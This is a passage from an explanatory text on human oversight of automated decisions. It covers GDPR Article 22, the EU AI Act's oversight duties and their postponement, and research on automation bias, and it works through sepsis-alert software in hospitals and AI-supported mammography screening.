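Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the authorities treat the decision as solely automated.

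By this standard, if a clerk approves every refusal without reading it, the refusals legally count as decisions made by software alone, even though a person is nominally involved. The same could be true of decisions made by the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic. A company in Uber's position needs records of what its reviewers looked at and why they agreed with the software. Evidence that they sometimes disagree with it also helps.

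The guidelines do not require the reviewer to be accurate. A conscientious reviewer who considers all the data and then replaces good decisions with worse ones still satisfies them.

Article 22 may change, but the existing version applies until the EU institutions agree on amendments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but final talks can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance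 on Digital Omnibus*.

### What a high-risk system must allow its overseer to do

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Act excludes software for detecting financial fraud from its credit-scoring category, so the fraud classifier from the first section would probably not have to meet these requirements.

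According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that develops a high-risk AI system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it (the deployer) to carry out, or do both.

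Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in this table are for a hypothetical tool that scores job applications.

| The overseer must be able to | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | A recruiter knows that the tool handles career breaks badly, and notices when scores suddenly fall |
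| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter remembers that a low score can make a good application look worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter interviews somebody the tool rejected |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | The recruiter halts the tool when it starts rejecting everyone |

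Unlike many rules on oversight, Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. It also covers the information a reviewer needs, which the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 lacked. But it doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a provider could comply with a system that acts by itself while a person watches.

The ability to override is also less useful if the recruiter sees only the tool's shortlist, because the recruiter never sees the strong candidates the tool rejected. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the risks, which might be a reason to show reviewers some rejected applications. It does not specify how many to show, or where to set the threshold for the shortlist.

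### The two-person check

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A single reviewer with the fraud clerk's figures, who confirms 80% of true matches and 10% of false ones, lets through a lot of errors. If two such reviewers judge independently and a match needs both to confirm it, they confirm 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of true matches and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of false ones. False identifications fall by nine-tenths, but the pair rejects 36% of true matches, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. Requiring both to agree sets a stricter threshold, which makes sense where wrongly stopping somebody is much worse than missing a match.

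Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph of a lookalike may make the same mistake, and a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer may repeat it. Requiring reviewers to work "separately" guards against copying, but not against errors caused by a bad photograph. In the F/A-18 shootdown, several units may have agreed partly because they shared the same false information.

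The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats two reviewers as disproportionate. Police forces are among the main users of facial recognition, so many searches that could lead to an arrest may need only one reviewer.

### The deployer's duties

A provider can build an override button into an AI system, but the deployer decides whether employees have the time and permission to use it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

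If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, since few would otherwise know there was anything to contest.

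Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect face stricter rules. They need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They do not need authorisation when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match.

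Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it does not define "necessary support" or limit how many cases one person may review. It requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the logs record overrides, an inspector could use them to find a reviewer who approved 400 cases in an hour. Six months is often too short to find out whether the approvals were right, since a borrower may take years to default.

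### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

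Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Further copies of the same model get the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using an old tool indefinitely without meeting these rules, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to decisions that the tool made alone.

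The European Union also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help staff develop this understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission can limit some requirements for AI in products, potentially including Article 14, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by August 2027.

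In the meantime, organisations can prepare using the guideline on Article 14 that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published. The Commission is due to issue its own guidelines on the requirements for providers and deployers.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that better guidelines won't help much if people can't do what the law requires of them. He surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasised that officials could use discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, or required human input to be meaningful. Green concludes from research on human judgement that people generally can't perform these functions reliably, because they are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

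He also argues that ineffective oversight does harm of its own, because oversight rules can legitimise the systems they are supposed to control. A government that might have rejected a flawed system can adopt it on the grounds that an official will check the results. When the system fails, the official is a convenient person to blame.

The second part of the argument depends on whether the promise of human review makes people more willing to use algorithms. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested a similar question in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an online experiment with 292 participants. For each prediction, participants chose between the recommendations of an algorithm and those of an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

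Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and human involvement made the final decisions less accurate overall. The higher uptake and lower accuracy are much as Green would predict, though the increase in uptake was modest, and a volunteer making predictions online is quite different from a ministry buying software.

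### Overseeing a discriminatory system

In a more realistic test by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The researchers later interviewed some participants and held workshops with experts and policymakers.

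The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them. In this experiment, making the system fair reduced bias more than human oversight did. In the interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that the participants needed guidance about when to override the system.

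It is not surprising that reviewers failed to notice discrimination, since it is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of male applicants and 50% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews 20 men and 20 women would expect to see it recommend 12 men and 10 women. But a fair tool that recommended 55% of each group would produce a gap of two or more in favour of men nearly a third of the time by chance, so even a perfectly attentive recruiter could not conclude much from it.

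With 2,000 applicants of each sex, the expected numbers are 1,200 men and 1,000 women, and a fair tool would almost never produce such a gap by chance. An analyst with all the records could detect the problem in an afternoon. This is a strong reason to give the task to somebody who monitors the whole system, and to ask individual reviewers to look for errors they can see, such as a qualification the software misread.

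### Whether awareness of automation bias helps

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the causes of the bias, which include the system's design and the setting where people use it. A provider can warn a recruiter about over-relying on the system, but the recruiter's employer decides how many applications the recruiter must process in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should require only awareness or regulate the risk of bias directly.

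Awareness is also difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but cannot easily tell whether a tired reviewer still has it in mind. If the reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation, automation bias is only one possible explanation, since the reviewer may have considered the case carefully and made an honest mistake.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) provides some indirect evidence that awareness can matter. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, which compared how closely people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. Participants showed no extra deference to the algorithm. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from software or a person.

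That pattern did not appear in the third experiment, in which all the participants were civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and a paragraph in a user manual would probably affect officials less than a national scandal.

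The experiments also complicate the usual account of automation bias. People may accept bad advice from software for the same reasons they accept it from a colleague. If so, a warning specifically about machines addresses only part of the problem. Wrong advice from software can still do harm, because one faulty system can give it to every reviewer in the country.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

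A regulator could measure whether reviewers catch errors instead of arguing about what they have in mind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulties. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. Experiments give better evidence but cost more, and their results may not apply to another workplace or an updated system.

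An inspector could test reviewers by planting known errors among real cases, as airport security does with fictional weapons. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors would pass 19% of the time if the test had five planted errors and a pass mark of four, but less than 1% of the time if it had 20 and a pass mark of 16. The inspector should also include correct decisions, or a reviewer could pass by overriding everything.

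Green proposes replacing the reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. A government agency would first have to justify its decision to use an algorithm and, if it planned to rely on human review, show evidence that such review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. Under this rule, Michigan would have had to justify its fraud software before taking anyone's tax refund.

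In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that democracies should be as cautious about trusting the overseers of AI as they are about trusting officials to be competent and honest. His proposals include collective decisions, limited terms of office, transparency and a way to challenge overseers in court.

The AI Act requires a weaker form of institutional oversight. Before using many Annex III systems, public bodies and some private ones, including lenders that score people's credit, will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures. They will have to notify the authorities of the results, but they won't need public approval or experimental evidence that their reviewers can catch mistakes.

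Institutional oversight can't entirely replace individual review. An agency that approves a system in advance doesn't know about the applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts, and a person who wants a hearing needs somebody to talk to. Reviewers' failures in experiments don't prove that removing reviewers would be better, and in Michigan, fewer accusations were wrong when a person had taken part.

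Sterz and colleagues answer Green more constructively by asking what an effective overseer needs. They list enough power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Articles 14 and 26 cover power and information fairly well but do much less about intentions. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest that intentions are a real obstacle, since a recruiter who puts the company first may recognise an unfair recommendation and follow it anyway. An employer could help by stating in writing when recruiters should override the system and by not penalising them for doing so.

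Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Those standards were late, which was one of the official reasons for the delay, so the committees writing them may still have time to add these references.

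## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Many hospitals use software that monitors patients for sepsis and alerts a nurse or doctor, so they have years of experience with the kind of oversight that European law will soon require. More than half of surveyed US health systems use electronic alerts, and nearly all have one for sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software can't treat anyone, so an alert helps only if somebody acts on it.

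### Sepsis and the running score

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults each year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Common symptoms include fever, a high heart rate and a low white blood cell count, all of which can have other causes.

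Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and patients do better if treatment starts early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a patient with a 15% risk of dying would face a risk of about 17.5% after a four-hour delay. A doctor still has much more time than a Patriot crew, usually enough to examine the patient, order a blood test and look again an hour later.

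The best-known prediction model is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies electronic records systems to 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015. The model gives a fixed weight to each relevant item in a patient's record, combines the weighted items into a score from 0 to 100, and recalculates it every 15 minutes. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is meant to be the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

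A patient might score 3 at noon, 5 when a nurse records a faster heartbeat, and 7 after a worrying blood test result. In a hospital with a threshold of 6, the score of 7 triggers an alert. If the score really were the percentage probability of sepsis, that threshold would suit a hospital that considered a missed case about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these hospitalisations.

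With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). The researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

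The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who objected that Epic's analysis identified sepsis from billing codes alone, though the researcher did not think the analysis was wrong.

An alert is most useful when doctors haven't already recognised the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the sepsis patients it missed did get timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who were missed by the model and not treated in time. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated in time, and it flagged 38 patients in total for each of them.

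Wong's team reported these results for one threshold, shown in the second row of the table. The other rows are rough estimates from the bell-curve model in the first section. A sensitivity of 33% with a false-alarm rate of 17% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, which means that the scores of patients with and without sepsis overlapped heavily. The table assumes that staff check each flagged patient once.

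| Sepsis cases detected | Hospitalisations flagged | Checks per day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 2,600 (7%) | 8 | 15% |
| 33% (threshold of 6) | 6,971 (18%) | 22 | 12% |
| 60% | about 15,800 (41%) | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | about 24,600 (64%) | 77 | 8% |

If each check took ten minutes, the hospital would need less than four hours of work a day at the actual threshold and about 13 hours a day to detect 80% of cases. Raising detection from 60% to 80% adds about 16 false alarms for each extra case detected. By the simple cost rule, a hospital should accept those extra alarms if it considers a missed case more than 16 times as bad as an unnecessary check. But it would then be flagging nearly two-thirds of its patients, and could reasonably have nurses check everyone on a schedule instead.

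The real workload could be much larger, because a patient whose score stays high can trigger alerts repeatedly. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who responded to every alert would have made 109 evaluations for each case of sepsis. Epic replied that a higher threshold suits attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce their work, but with a model this weak it would also leave most cases undetected.

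### When the model learns from doctors' suspicions

A sepsis model can look accurate because its inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. Suppose that at 2pm a doctor notices a patient is feverish and confused, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record, and at 2:15pm the model's score jumps. At 6pm the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. Measured against that time, the model gave almost four hours' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

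The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which Epic's model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

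Removing antibiotic orders from the model's inputs helps, but doctors' suspicions also affect which patients count as having sepsis. Sepsis-3, the standard definition, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers who work from electronic records usually infer the suspicion from a culture order combined with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is therefore not counted as a case, and the model is not penalised for failing to flag them.

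Alerts can also make the model look better after launch. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may then count in the records as a correctly predicted case. Researchers can avoid this by having experts review the records by hand, but this is slow and the experts may disagree.

### How clinicians responded to TREWS

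The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, was much better at getting a response. It marks a patient with an icon in the electronic record instead of interrupting with a pop-up. The doctor can click the icon to see why the system raised the alert, then record whether the patient has sepsis. Nurses can look at an alert first and pass it on if the patient seems worse.

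*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of results from five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 encounters, raised 31,591 alerts and detected 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

More detailed figures from the Johns Hopkins team allow a comparison between these clinicians and the fraud clerk, who confirmed 80% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis, according to a later analysis of the records, and about 25% of the others. About 27% of the alerts they evaluated were real, compared with 51% of those they confirmed, but they also rejected more than 2,000 alerts for patients with sepsis. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since some patients may have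 developed sepsis only after the evaluation, and the later analysis could also be wrong.

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis. This is reasonable, because such patients are less likely to have sepsis, but it reduces the benefit of the alert, because doctors would probably have noticed the patients with obvious symptoms anyway. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts in the evening and at night, even after the researchers accounted for how patients presented.

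In a 2022 study, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined whether patients survived more often when clinicians responded quickly to alerts. Their sample was 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, after adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

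### Why the TREWS result does not prove that alerts save lives

Among patients with a TREWS alert, the study compared those whose clinicians confirmed the alert promptly with those whose clinicians did not. The clinicians' responses were not randomly assigned.

An invented example shows how the gap could arise even if confirming an alert had no effect. Suppose half the patients have an obvious form of sepsis with 14% mortality, and half have a confusing form with 22% mortality. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Mortality is then 16.7% among patients with a prompt confirmation and 20% among the rest, a difference of 3.3 percentage points.

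The researchers adjusted for measured differences between patients, so those differences can't be the whole explanation. But they couldn't adjust for factors they hadn't measured. A doctor who answers alerts quickly may also be more attentive in other ways, or may work on a ward with enough nurses, and either would help patients survive even without the alert.

The alerts could plausibly have helped by leading clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. When clinicians confirmed an alert promptly, the first antibiotic order came about 1.85 hours sooner after the alert than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. If the 4% figure is right, this would lower mortality by roughly 7%, much less than the 18.7% in the study. Other treatment prompted by the confirmation may explain some of the difference, and confounding probably explains some too. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers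 are also entitled to revenue from the system through a licensing agreement, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

### Tuning an alert

The most direct way for a hospital to make alerts more useful is to show clinicians a sample of past patients who would have triggered one and ask which warnings they would have wanted. If they reject most of them, the threshold is probably too low, or the alert needs another condition. At one hospital, feedback from clinicians led the TREWS team to hold back the alert until a patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. This reduces false alarms but delays the warning for some patients.

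The next step is a silent trial, in which the software calculates alerts but staff don't see them. The hospital learns how many alerts to expect and on which wards, without affecting treatment. The TREWS team set a threshold for each hospital to catch 80% of past cases, ran the alert in the background while monitoring its volume, and then let a small group of staff try it before the full launch.

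A threshold that works in one hospital can be wrong in another. Across nine hospitals, Epic's first model performed worse at those with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The right threshold can also differ between wards. Many cancer patients have a low white blood cell count because of their treatment, so a score that is alarming in a healthy 30-year-old in the emergency department may be normal for them. The threshold should also depend on who receives the alert. A rapid-response nurse whose whole job is to check flagged patients can handle more alerts than a surgeon.

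Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts, for example by blocking new ones about a patient for eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but can hide a patient's deterioration unless a sharp rise in the score overrides the block.

None of these settings stays right permanently. Michigan Medicine reported that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The model had not changed. One hospital described by CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, set its threshold at 6% and then monitored how often alerts fired in each location and how many got a response within 30 minutes. Probably 50 to 60% did, which the hospital considered too low.

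### Alarm fatigue on the wards

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If staff were equally likely to acknowledge correct and false alerts, a model that detected 60% of sepsis cases would have prompted a response in only about 8% of sepsis cases. At Johns Hopkins's 89% response rate, the same model would have prompted a response in 53% of them.

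The two systems differed in many ways, including accuracy, so alarm fatigue can't explain all of this gap. Some doctors may also have treated the patient without acknowledging the alert. Better evidence comes from comparisons within TREWS. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Clinicians who had recently used the system were more likely to respond. It therefore seems that a system can send too many alerts for clinicians to keep up with, or too few for them to stay familiar with it.

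### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. To compare the sites fairly, they looked at the threshold at each site that would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

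| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital copying another's setting could easily get far too many alerts or far too few. Michigan's results also show how a lower base rate can obscure a model's improvement. The new model detected 60% of sepsis cases there, compared with 33% for the original in 2021, at the same 17% false-alarm rate. Its positive predictive value rose only from 12% to 13%, largely because sepsis was rarer in the new sample. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

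The 60% figure excludes people who developed sepsis in the first hour of care before a complete blood count was available, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. If these patients count as misses, the model detected about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A faster blood test might help some of them more than changing the threshold would.

The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The model typically identified the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the site. However, the study included only cases that someone eventually treated.

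The workload remains heavy, as staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one who developed it within four hours. Over a whole hospital stay the figure fell to between four and eight, so the model may be better at identifying patients to monitor than patients who need a doctor immediately. Suppressing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest were still false. Wong and colleagues suggest sorting them through bedside checks by nurses or short team meetings.

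### What randomised trials have found

A model's accuracy doesn't settle whether it helps patients, since even an inaccurate alert might help by bringing someone to the bedside. Testing this requires randomising who gets the alerts. The largest such trial covered here, SCREEN, ran on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. According to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert ran on every ward from the start, but staff could not see it until the researchers made it visible, which they did for five more wards every two months, in random order. This stepped-wedge design lets every ward have the alert eventually while still providing a comparison group.

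The alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Patients with an alert were also more likely to get a lactate test and intravenous fluids, which suggests that staff were responding to the alerts. The pandemic complicates the result because some wards switched to treating COVID-19 patients during the trial, and the wards with alerts were mostly observed later. The analysis therefore had to separate the effect of the alerts from other changes during the trial.

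SCREEN's alert was based on the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a bedside score that uses only breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The alert didn't use machine learning, so the benefit can't have come from sophisticated prediction. More likely, the alert gave staff a reason to look again at patients whose warning signs were already in the record.

Trials of machine-learning alerts have been smaller and their results less consistent. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that in a Thai hospital, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with an alert, compared with 60.1% without one, though the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, report no material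 effect in a 2025 randomised trial of emergency-department alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

A randomised project with 598 emergency patients compared standard care with a warning sent to both the doctor and a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software, because a second person knew that the patient might need antibiotics quickly.

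*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found 19% lower mortality with alerts. But pooling studies doesn't remove their biases. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with staff training and new treatment rules, and a simple comparison of deaths before and after can't separate the alert's effect from that of the other changes.

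Wong and colleagues measured the revised Epic model's accuracy but not whether patients lived longer, and they call for research on mortality. A group of hospitals still using the original version could do this research by upgrading in random order, as the Saudi wards did, and comparing deaths during the rollout.

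## Breast screening with AI and radiologists

Researchers have tested AI more thoroughly in breast screening than in sepsis care. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI and then tracked cancers for two years. In most screening programmes a radiologist also looks at every examination and can catch the software's misses as well as its false alarms.

### Two readers for every mammogram

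A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram in most organised European programmes, and that if either is suspicious, a discussion usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. German readers work independently, but in the Swedish region that ran the trial, the second reader can see the first one's verdict.

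Double reading takes a lot of work. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that it finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Two readers still miss some cancers. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, generally have a worse prognosis, and in retrospect 20 to 30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

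AI could help by sorting examinations by risk, so that only the riskier ones get two readers, or by marking suspicious areas on the image. It could also replace one of the two readers, flag a radiologist's "normal" verdict as possibly wrong, or clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist. It won't necessarily improve screening, since an older generation of marking software increased false alarms and costs without enough benefit to justify its use.

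### Sorting by risk in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) recruited women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists turned on only after reading the images without them.

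An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues shows how well the score separated the women:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In standard double reading, most second readings are of women in the top row, who almost certainly have no detectable cancer. In MASAI, only the group with by far the highest base rate of cancer had a second reading.

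The full results are in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and in the two-year follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading | Statistically significant? |
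|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | No (p = 0.08) |
| False alarms (recalled without cancer) | 772 | 765 | No (p = 0.92) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | Yes (p = 0.01) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |
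| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | No test reported |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, while doing 44% fewer readings. Lowering their recall threshold alone would have produced many more false alarms, so the AI made them better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. In the bell-curve model from the first section, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

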